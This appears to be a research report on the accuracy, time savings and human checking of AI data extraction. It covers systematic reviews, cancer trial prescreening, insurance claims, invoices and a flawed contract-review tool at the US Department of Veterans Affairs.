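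Reviewers' corrections could be used to refit the confidence score, but they come only from fields that the old score flagged. In the invented example, 28.7% of the flagged values were wrong, compared with 2% of the accepted ones and 10% overall. Refitting on flagged fields alone would leave out the 140 errors that scored high enough to avoid review. If the 480.00 on the stationery invoice scores 0.98, nobody corrects it, so the refitting data contain no evidence for scoring similar values differently.

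The review log also contains the reviewers' mistakes. It would record the 215 missed errors as correct values and the 21 spoiled values as corrections. A program trained on it could learn to assign high confidence to the plausible errors that people tend to overlook.

Suspicious outputs can be wrong much more often than ordinary ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert checked 100 AI-generated claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Three of the 11 claims on which automatic judges had disagreed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 chosen at random. The raw error rate was 5%, but the estimate fell to 3.2% after the researchers adjusted for how rare disputed claims were. For the same reason, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) keeps its random sample separate from records that a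 screening program had picked out.

Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system adds reviewers' corrections to the prompts for later documents. This can prevent repeats of errors that reviewers notice, but not of errors that always pass the threshold and the rule checks, because reviewers never correct those.

Random audits of accepted fields can supply the missing data if the organisation weights the results properly. If it audits 300 of the 7,000 accepted fields, each audited field represents about 23 and should count 23 times as much as a flagged field that reviewers checked. Six errors in the audit would then represent about 140 among the accepted fields. The organisation should also reserve some audited documents for choosing the new threshold, so that the score and the threshold don't rely on the same data.

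## Measured error rates in systematic reviews

Some of the best measurements of AI extraction with human verification come from systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and extract the same data from each so they can compare or combine the results. One wrong number can change the conclusion, so review teams often have two people extract the data. Anyone testing an AI system then has human-extracted values to compare with its output, and colleagues who are used to settling differences. The articles also remain available, so researchers can check disputed values against them.

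### What a second person adds

In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk for people who write reviews, Gartlehner (2025) gives ranges of error rates from earlier studies: 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person checked the work, and 14% to 16% with independent double extraction. The ranges come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but most of the benefit seems to come from having a second person at all. Independence made much less difference than for the students' data sheets, where double entry was far better than a visual check. The students only had to copy numbers, whereas two people who read the same unclear article can both misunderstand it.

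Independent double extraction also takes more time. Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023), in *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, cite a randomised trial in which it took an average of 172 minutes per study, compared with 107 minutes when one person extracted the data and another verified it.

In the trial of Data Abstraction Assistant, linking each value to its place in the article did not reduce errors. The error rate was 17% when the checker had the links, 16% with an ordinary check and 15% with independent double extraction. The method with links also took about 20 minutes longer per article than the ordinary check. But extractors had to create the links themselves, so software that adds them automatically might save time.

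### Claude and a reviewer in six live reviews

The largest comparison of AI-assisted and human extraction is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked within six ongoing reviews, on topics such as hospital infections, bereavement and tobacco use among children. Two teams extracted the same 9,341 items from 63 studies. In the human team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI team, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

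Gartlehner (2024), in an earlier talk with the same title, describes how the researchers identified errors. An adjudicator who did not know which team had produced which values compared the two sets. Where they differed, the adjudicator checked the article, identified the team that had made the mistake and rated its severity. A second adjudicator reviewed those decisions, and a third settled any disagreement. A *major error* was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

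The table combines the published results with the breakdown by error type from the 2025 talk. Percentages are shares of all items, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Result | Claude, checked by a person | Person, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 9.0% (8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
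| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated value | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI team made about 190 fewer errors in total, but there was no clear difference in major errors. It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, a reduction of about a third.

Omissions made up about 60% of each team's errors, and every one was missed by a person assigned to check that the data were complete. These checkers also missed about 75 fabricated values in the AI team's data. The human team's data contained fabricated values too, but fewer.

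The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the difference in total errors. They are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but each study supplied nearly 150 items on average, and errors in the same article tend to occur together. In early results from two of the reviews, which Gartlehner presented in 2024, error rates differed far more between reviews than between methods. The error rate was 5.5% for the AI team and 6.5% for the human team in a review of programmes to prevent mental disorders in children, and 13.6% and 15.4% in the bereavement review. The AI team had a lower rate of major errors in the first review (1.3% compared with 2.0%) but a higher rate in the bereavement review (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

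The time saved also varied. The median time fell from 113 minutes to 45 for tobacco use, but rose from 60 to 85 for a review of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery. The researchers found it hard to record time consistently, so the figures for single reviews are rough.

The AI team's positive predictive value was 99.2%, even though 3.3% of all items were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated. In their 2023 pilot study, Gartlehner and colleagues counted a false positive only when the model supplied a value that the article did not contain, and grouped other wrong values with the omissions. The same rule would explain the 99.2%. If all wrong values counted as false positives, as the term ordinarily implies, the figure would be nearer 95%.

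The study is strong evidence that a model can replace the first of two people without making the data worse. It doesn't show what share of Claude's errors the checkers missed, because that would also require knowing how many errors Claude made before anyone checked its work. It also didn't test confidence scores or flags, since the checkers reviewed the whole extraction. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model can improve accuracy, while the more cautious journal version concluded only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

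### When the human data are wrong

An AI system's measured accuracy depends on the data that researchers compare it with. Suppose a model gets 95% of items right, the human reference data are also 95% right, and their errors are unrelated. The two will both be right on only

0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

of items. Unless someone goes back to the articles, the model will seem to make nearly twice as many errors as it really does.

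In a 2023 pilot, Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude 2 without a reviewer on 160 items from ten psoriasis trials. One person had extracted the reference data and another had checked them, but they still contained 21 minor errors, such as a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 instead of 11.1. After correcting these, the researchers found that Claude 2 had made 6 errors, for an accuracy of 96.3%. Its accuracy could have been as low as 83% if they had used the uncorrected data.

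Rechecking only the disagreements misses mistakes that both sides share, so the error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% in the six reviews are minimum estimates. Counting shared mistakes would raise both rates equally and leave the difference between the teams unchanged, but the final data could be less accurate than either rate implies.

Some differences between the two teams' answers are not errors. The teams disagreed on 22.8% of the items in the six reviews, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%. So on at least 2.8% of the items, or about 260, they gave different answers and the adjudicators counted neither as wrong. In an example from Gartlehner's 2024 talk, one team extracted the results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other extracted the results for those who had followed the trial's plan. The article reported both numbers, and the instructions did not make clear which one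 the review needed.

*OpenExtract* (2026), which presents an open tool for extracting data from health studies, reports that many extraction questions have no single right answer. On 150 items from ten papers, two researchers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.925. One of them agreed less with the models, with a kappa of 0.784 for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 0.763 for DeepSeek. But the researchers had discussed how to interpret the items, and the prompts could not fully capture those discussions, so some of the models' apparent inaccuracy may come from missing instructions.

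### Smaller tests with a reviewer

Two smaller studies found larger benefits from combining AI with a person. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested TrialMind, which searches for studies, selects them and extracts their data, with links to the source that users can inspect. In a pilot with two participants and ten studies each, AI assistance raised extraction accuracy by 23.5% and cut the time by 63.4%. With only two participants, one person's speed or experience could account for much of the improvement.

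*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a similar pilot of LEADS, a model built for medical research articles. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial publications, half of them with LEADS's answers as a reference. With the answers, accuracy was 85% rather than 80%, and the average task took 83.3 seconds rather than 113.9. The participants said the answers needed checking but helped them find the right part of the article. Even a wrong answer may be more useful than a blank form, since it could lead the reader to the right table.

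Participants in these pilots recorded their results for each task, so the researchers could compare speed and accuracy directly. But neither pilot measured how many of the AI's errors people accepted, or tested whether a confidence score would have helped them find more of those errors.

### Confidence labels on cancer trials

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts survival times and response rates from cancer trials and uses confidence to decide which values a person should check. In the test, the system combined Gemini 3 Flash, a DeepSeek reasoning model and a customised version of Gemma 4 from HopeAI, which employs some of the researchers. The system proposed a value, reread the article to correct it, and repeated this for three rounds. It then labelled the value as high, medium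 or low confidence according to how consistent the rounds were.

The researchers tested it on 30 trials of breast, lung and stomach cancer. Each of the 804 entries consisted of an estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval, and all three numbers had to match the article exactly.

| Label | Entries | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 (90.4%) | 71 |
| Medium | 29 | 12 (41.4%) | 17 |
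| Low | 34 | 8 (23.5%) | 26 |

The medium and low labels were good warnings, since about two out of three of the 63 entries with those labels had an error. But these entries contained only 43 of the 114 errors, and the other 71 had a high label. An error that survives three rounds of correction looks just as consistent as a correct value. Treated as a score with three levels, the labels have an AUROC of about 0.68, no better than the simple scores that did poorly on Kumar's invoices.

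Ren and colleagues therefore added a flag based on the source instead of the model's consistency. It marks high-confidence values from poor sources, such as a blurred graph, and values that could come from more than one version of a trial's results. For instance, a trial may publish survival figures after two years and again after five, both correct for their date. Of the 71 high-confidence errors, 50 had one of these source problems.

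The researchers calculate that using both kinds of flag would make 783 of the 804 entries (97.4%) correct. This assumes that reviewers correct every flagged error, as Nowak and colleagues did in their simulation. If reviewers missed a fifth of the 93 flagged errors, accuracy would be about 95%. The results don't show how many correct values came from poor sources, so it is unclear how much people would have to check. For example, if most of the survival figures came from blurred graphs, people would have to check most of them.

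The system did better than a single request to a model. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one lung cancer article and asked for all the results at once, only 55.6% of the entries for overall survival were right. The model assigned one patient group's figure to another in several places and left out two groups. The full system, running on the same model, got all of these entries right. The researchers chose this single article to illustrate the problem, but it shows how much the extraction method can matter even with a recent model.

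### AI without a reviewer

Many more studies test the AI alone. They measure how many errors a reviewer would have to find, but not how many would remain after review.

Accuracy depends on what the model has to extract. In the study by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit extracted the study design completely from all 30 articles, and GPT-4o from 29. For the result that mattered most to each review, the numbers fell to 22 and 21. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reported a similar drop for GPT-4o, from 81.6% on background items to 64.4% on outcomes. Asking the model to reflect on its answers raised its background score only to 85.0%. Errors in outcomes do the most damage because researchers combine these numbers in a meta-analysis.

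*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) tested Smart Tags, an extraction feature of the review platform Nested Knowledge, in a review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. On average, Smart Tags got 72.9% of the items in each article right. Another 13.4% were incorrect, 7.9% were missing, 5.3% were incomplete, and the rest needed human interpretation. Costs, the subject of the review, had the highest rate of incorrect extractions, at 25.4%. The researchers found no fabricated values, so checking that each number appeared in the article might have caught few of these errors.

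Vivekanantha and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on studies of repeat knee surgery. They graded strictly, so if an article gave an average, a standard deviation and a range, the model had to report all three. Each model was fully correct on about 85% of the items, and many of the other answers were incomplete rather than wrong. The two models took 27 and 36 minutes and cost $3.22 in total. The same surgeon in training approved the human reference data and graded the models' answers, knowing which answers came from the models. This may have affected close decisions.

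The table compares the share of items that each system got fully right.

| System | Items | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 160 from psoriasis trials | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 504 background items from 36 studies | 92.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same 504 | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | The same 504 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 208 outcomes from the same 36 studies | 64.4% |
| Elicit | 90 from three reviews | 88.9% |
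| GPT-4o | The same 90 | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 384 from knee surgery studies | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same 384 | 84.9% |
| Nested Knowledge Smart Tags | Items from studies of pancreatic cancer costs | 72.9% |

The oldest model, Claude 2, has the highest score at 96.3%, above even the 91.0% that later versions of Claude achieved with a human checker in the six live reviews. This doesn't mean that models have become worse. The psoriasis trials used to test Claude 2 were well reported, the items were clearly defined, and the researchers had refined their prompts on three of the ten test articles. A team can only find out how a model will perform by testing it on the team's own articles and items.

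The pilot with Claude 2 also suggests that repeating an extraction can help find errors. When the researchers repeated theirs four weeks later, the model made five errors instead of six, and only one item was wrong both times, so comparing the two runs would have exposed most of the mistakes. Newer models may repeat their errors more often, as Ren and colleagues' high-confidence errors suggest.

Elicit reports a randomised non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. According to the company, its software fabricated 1.0% of 5,100 data points, matching the rate for experienced reviewers. That rate doesn't include missed data, which were about seven times as common as fabricated values in the six live reviews, so a system could rarely fabricate values and still leave out a lot. The company's announcement gives neither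 the margin nor the trial's omission rate.

### Randomised and larger trials

Two planned studies could answer questions that the existing ones leave open, though neither appears to have published results by early December 2026. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial. In the AI group, one participant uses the AI and then checks its output. In the other group, pairs of people carry out double extraction, the more demanding human method. Everyone works on the same ten published trials, which come from a database of known extraction errors in sleep medicine. They extract only the number of patients in each arm and the number who had a particular outcome. These items have clear answers, so the study should avoid most disputes over interpretation, but it won't show how the methods compare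 on more complex items.

The other study will use a much newer model than the six live reviews did. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a protocol for comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human checker with two people working without AI, on 100 trials in children. The study will count 4,400 items, leaving out those that depend on an earlier answer so that one mistake about a trial's main outcome doesn't count several times. As in the six reviews, the adjudicator will go back to the article only where the two teams disagree, so errors shared by both teams will go undetected.

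Under the protocol, the researchers will classify the errors in Claude's output for some of the trials before a person checks it, then see whether Claude can find and correct them itself. The earlier work did not include this step. If the researchers also compared the unchecked output with the checked version, they could calculate how many errors the person caught, missed and introduced.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

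Cochrane, which sets widely used standards for health reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently and considers this highly desirable for other study characteristics. The protocol for Claude Sonnet 4.6 notes that teams short of time or money may instead have one person extract and another verify. The method in the six live reviews, AI extraction followed by a human check, is similar. It does not meet Cochrane's rule for outcome data as written, because the checker sees the model's values and so is not a second independent extractor.

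Helms Andersen and colleagues propose using AI as the second extractor. This comes closer to Cochrane's rule because the two extractions stay independent, but the rule refers to two reviewers, and the proposal replaces one of them with software.

Cochrane has also issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement makes researchers responsible for the final review, including the decision to use AI. It requires them to report openly how they used AI, and a person must supervise the work. The four organisations also endorse the RAISE (Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, which advise teams to document their AI methods, validate the output, keep monitoring performance and train users.

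Health agencies that rely on these reviews take a similar position. In a 2024 statement described by Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, urged caution and called for transparency and human supervision. Canada's Drug Agency has built on that statement and encourages the use of AI only where it is appropriate and valuable. ISPOR, the health economics society, has published a ten-part checklist for reporting work with language models. It covers accuracy, fact-checking and reproducibility.

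Researchers have not agreed on how accurate AI extraction must be, or even how to measure its accuracy. A team that follows the guidance on supervision and reporting must still decide for itself whether a 9% error rate is acceptable.

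## Measured error rates in patient records, insurance claims and invoices

Patient records are longer and less orderly than research articles, and a mistake in extracting data from one can affect a patient's treatment. The best evidence on AI-assisted extraction from these records is a randomised trial in which research staff extracted the information used to decide whether cancer patients can join a clinical trial. With AI assistance, staff got more items right but worked no faster. Businesses that use AI-assisted extraction tend to report how much less checking people do, which doesn't show whether the final data became more accurate.

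### A randomised trial with cancer charts

Before a hospital can offer a cancer patient a place in a clinical trial, someone has to find details such as the cancer's stage in the patient's record. *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening for oncology trials* (Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues, 2026) is a non-inferiority trial that compared staff working alone with staff using an AI language model on the records of 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer.

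The trial's 2024 interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes the method. Two research coordinators reviewed charts in blocks of 20, and whether they saw the AI's annotations was randomised. They extracted 13 items, including the type and stage of the cancer, earlier treatment and *biomarkers* (measurable features of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that can determine which drugs will work). Two or three clinicians decided the correct answers without knowing which method the coordinators had used. The non-inferiority margin was five percentage points.

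| Result | Staff alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct, averaged across charts | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| Average time per chart | 37.8 minutes | 37.4 minutes |

Staff with AI were significantly more accurate, a stronger result than non-inferiority. On a chart with 13 items, they would get about 3.1 wrong instead of 3.8. Both error rates are far above the 6.57% that Garza and colleagues calculated for record abstraction, partly because the scoring was strict. According to the trial's registry entry, which the website Syfrah reproduces, an item counted as correct only if it exactly matched the clinicians' answer.

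Accuracy improved most on biomarkers, staging and the cancer's response to treatment. In OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, the lead researcher reports 91% accuracy on biomarkers with AI and 81% without, so AI roughly halved the errors. But AI made staff less accurate on ECOG performance status, a scale of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Parikh says staff did worse with AI in areas where it was badly wrong, which he attributes to automation bias. In other areas they rejected correct AI answers and did worse than the AI would have done alone.

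According to the interim report, AI alone got 63.5% of the items right on the first 74 charts, compared with 76.7% for staff alone and 78.7% for staff with AI. The error rate was therefore 36.5% for AI alone and 21.3% when a coordinator worked with it, a reduction of about two-fifths. This is good evidence that human review removes errors, but the coordinators could read the whole chart as well as check the AI's annotations. A quick look at each suggested value might have removed far fewer errors.

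The trial had only two coordinators, so it shows how results vary between charts better than how they vary between people. It ran from August 2023 to July 2024, so it also provides little evidence of what current models would add. The software's maker, Mendel.ai, paid for the study. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* states that the company had no role in the design or analysis, but Parikh's disclosures to the American Society of Clinical Oncology include stock in the company and advisory work for it. The researchers submitted the trial to the public registry about a month after it ended, but the interim report had already named chart-level accuracy as the main outcome, which makes it less likely that they chose that outcome after seeing the final results.

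Winship's article also quotes Parikh's estimate that the improvement could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. The trial measured the accuracy of individual items, not how many patients joined a clinical trial. Staff also took as long over each chart as before, so the estimate depends on better data helping them recognise eligible patients they would otherwise have missed.

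### Why no time was saved

Parikh's explanation is that staff stopped searching for information and spent the time checking the AI's work instead. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the total time per chart how the coordinators divided it. Parikh also suggests that the extra checking may help prevent over-reliance. If so, it was not enough for ECOG status, where staff with AI did worse than staff without it. Beck and colleagues likewise found that people spent as long on the figures they misjudged as on those they judged correctly.

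Early results had suggested that AI saved time. On the first 74 charts, the median time was 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 minutes without, a reduction of 22%. In *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, a report on the trial's 2025 conference results, Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg give a median of 32 minutes per chart and say only that AI did not slow the work. The early difference may have been chance. Staff may also have become quicker at working without AI, perhaps by taking less care, since their unaided accuracy was 76.7% in the interim analysis but 71.1% in the final one. Harder charts later in the trial could also explain the lower accuracy.

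The time saved also depends on the comparison group. In the six systematic reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, AI replaced the first of two people, and the median time per study fell by about a third. In the cancer trial, one person reviewed each chart with or without AI, so AI could save time only by making that person faster.

### Pain scores in two minutes

In a much smaller study, *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported a time saving of more than 90%. They used Microsoft Copilot to extract scores from the notes of 26 people who had received low-dose radiation for arthritis. The five scores per patient were a pain score from 0 to 10 at three points in time and an improvement score from 0 to 4 at the two points after treatment began. They prompted the model to quote the text that supported each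 value and to return "Not documented" if a value was missing or unclear.

Two people also extracted the scores independently and resolved their differences. The AI's output matched theirs for 72 of 78 pain scores (92.3%) and 49 of 52 improvement scores (94.2%). The researchers called all nine differences minor because none exceeded two points for pain or one category for improvement. But a two-point error on a ten-point scale is large when measuring how much a patient's pain has changed. The AI also found one pain score that the people had initially missed.

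Manual extraction took about 30 minutes per patient and the AI method about 2. Several features of the study help to explain why it saved so much more time than the cancer trial:

- **The documents.** The researchers had already gathered the relevant notes and sorted them by date, which left about ten pages per patient. Staff in the cancer trial had to find information across a patient's whole chart.
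- **The fields.** All five were scores that doctors had usually written in the notes. Many of the cancer items required staff to interpret test results or reconcile several documents.
- **The checking.** The AI time included only "light" verification, a few seconds per patient. In the cancer trial, staff with AI spent an average of 37.4 minutes on each chart.
- **The manual method.** Two people extracted every score and then settled their differences, which takes longer than one person working alone.

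Schwartz and colleagues also calculated accuracy from the AI's uncorrected output, so their study doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would remove. On a task this simple, the AI would probably still save time even with a proper check. If a reviewer spent a minute comparing each of the five values with its quotation, the total would rise to about 7 minutes, still about three-quarters less than 30. A reviewer who looked only at the quotations could still miss a second, conflicting score elsewhere in the notes.

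### Checking eligibility for clinical trials

In *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021) tested IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching on 318 breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. The software extracted details such as cancer stage and decided whether each patient could join any of four trials. It was right for 87.6% of patients when nobody had checked the details, and for 90.6% when staff had filled in missing details and resolved conflicting ones. The difference may suggest that verification raises accuracy.

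These percentages come from different patients, 201 in the unchecked group and 117 in the checked group, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The difference of three percentage points is well within what chance could produce. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of no checking to 10 points in favour of checking. For one detail, whether the tumour had a protein called HER2, accuracy was lower in the checked group (88.9%) than in the unchecked group (93%).

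The causes of the errors suggest more strongly that checking helped. Specialists attributed 11 errors in the unchecked group (5.5% of patients) to details that the software had worked out incorrectly, compared with one in the checked group (0.9%). As in the systematic reviews, some of the software's apparent errors were errors in the human reference data. The specialists found that 9 of the 36 apparent errors in the two groups were mistakes by the people who had screened the records by hand.

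People can also miss eligible patients. *Translating evidence into practice* tested a version of TrialGPT, an AI system for matching patients to trials, on 55 patients, 11 of whom were eligible for the trial. The AI found nine of the eligible patients, and manual screening found four. The AI also selected three ineligible patients, compared with one for manual screening. A person who checked only the 12 patients selected by the AI could have removed the three mistakes, but would not have found the two eligible patients it had missed.

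TrialGPT 2.0 ranks clinical trials that may suit a patient. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports that it cut clinicians' screening time by 55.0% across cohorts with 288 cases. Ranking trials differs from checking extracted fields because a good ranking can spare a clinician from reading about unsuitable trials. The top ten suggestions included at least one trial that clinicians had recommended in about 91% of cases, so in about 9% of cases, a clinician who read only those ten would have found none of the recommended trials.

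### An insurer that halved its review work

Large companies usually measure success by how much less work people do. Filcik reports that a large insurance organisation used confidence scores and source links from Microsoft's Content Understanding service to decide which extracted values most needed review. The new system cut the "human review burden" by nearly 50% and made setting up new types of form 75% faster than with the organisation's earlier systems. Microsoft's own engineers worked on the project.

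The headline results don't include the error rate before or after the change, or define review burden, which could mean fields, documents or hours of work. The one accuracy figure, more than 97%, is for identifying the type of each page, not for extracting values. If 97% of pages were classified correctly and errors were independent, about a quarter of ten-page files would contain at least one misclassified page.

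Halving the review work can leave the number of errors almost unchanged or greatly increase it. In an invented example, software extracts 10,000 fields and gets 560 wrong. Reviewers miss 20% of the wrong values they see and, for simplicity, never change a correct value to a wrong one.

| System | Fields reviewed | Wrong values reviewed | Wrong values accepted unseen | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
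| Old system | 4,000 | 500 | 60 | 160 |
| New system, good scores | 2,000 | 480 | 80 | 176 |
| New system, poor scores | 2,000 | 350 | 210 | 280 |

Both new systems cut review by 50%, but errors rise by only 10% with good scores, because reviewers skip mostly correct values, compared with 75% with poor scores. The insurer could also have ended up with fewer errors than before if the new software extracted values more accurately. To find out, the insurer would need to audit random samples of the final data from the old and new systems.

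Lieberthal and colleagues report a different measure for their insurance claims prototype, the accuracy of a financial forecast. Insurers estimate how much their open claims will eventually cost. When the researchers grouped claims by the severity ratings the AI had extracted, the error in the total estimate fell from 6.5% to 4.0%. This suggests that imperfect extracted data can still be useful, since some errors may cancel out across many claims. But the claims were synthetic, and a language model had written the notes that the prototype read. Real medical notes and adjusters' reports are likely to be less consistent. The result also doesn't show whether reviewing the extracted values would have improved the forecast.

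For invoices, Kumar and Jin and colleagues measured how well confidence scores separate right values from wrong ones, but not how many errors remained after real reviewers checked the output. Beck and colleagues measured the errors people missed when checking emissions figures. Their results suggest that the share of errors a company's reviewers miss will depend heavily on whether its software misreads numbers or picks the wrong ones.

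### What the measurements can show

An improvement in accuracy, time or review volume doesn't imply an improvement in the other two. The cancer trial found better accuracy but no time savings. The insurer reported less review but did not give an error rate.

| Source | Accuracy | Time or amount of review | Effect of human checking on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | 71.1% without AI, 76.5% with it | Almost unchanged | About two-fifths fewer errors than AI alone in the interim results |
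| Schwartz and colleagues | 92.3% and 94.2% agreement | Over 90% less time | Not measured |
| Haddad and colleagues | 87.6% unchecked, 90.6% checked | Not measured | Unclear, because the patients differed |
| Filcik | Over 97% for page type only | Nearly 50% less review | No error rate in the headline results |
| Lieberthal and colleagues | Experts' ratings of at least 4 out of 5 | Not measured | Not measured |

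Only the cancer trial compares an AI's own output with the results of a person using it on the same charts. The comparison gives only the net change, not how many AI errors the coordinators caught, how many they accepted, or how often they replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Parikh's account makes clear that they did all three.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In 2025 an AI tool produced badly wrong contract values for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) as the department decided which contracts to cancel. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), started on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it had selected.

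The tool first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then assessed whether the VA could do without the contract. For both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It gave the value of about 1,100 contracts as $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found two causes of wrong values. Sometimes the model received an outdated version of the contract that gave a misleadingly large amount, and sometimes it took an irrelevant number from the page. Looking up the number in the document would not have exposed either error, because the number was there. But the same figure appeared for about 1,100 contracts, which should have looked suspicious. Together, those contracts would have been worth about $37 billion. Accurate contract values were available in public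 databases, so the tool didn't need to extract them.

The tool also made recommendations when it had extracted nothing. For one contract, it marked every field "not found" but still classed the contract as one the VA could cancel, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A rule that sent any document with several empty fields to a person would have caught this contract before the software made a recommendation.

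ProPublica found that later clarifications to the prompt addressed past errors only where the model had failed to select a contract for cancellation, not where it had selected one wrongly.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts the tool selected. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments. The reporting does not show that a wrong contract value caused any cancellation. Lavingia acknowledged the errors but said that VA staff later corrected them and that no contract was ended without human review. According to a later ProPublica report, the VA said its decisions resulted from careful reviews at several levels by staff, including experts responsible for the contracts.

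It is unclear how closely those staff compared the tool's output with the contracts. Some VA employees told ProPublica that earlier that year, before Lavingia's tool, they had little time to defend contracts, in one case only a few hours. An internal email from that period limited their justifications to 255 characters. Neither limit is evidence of how staff reviewed the tool's list. VA employees also said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Democratic staff on a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than were on the lists the VA had given them.
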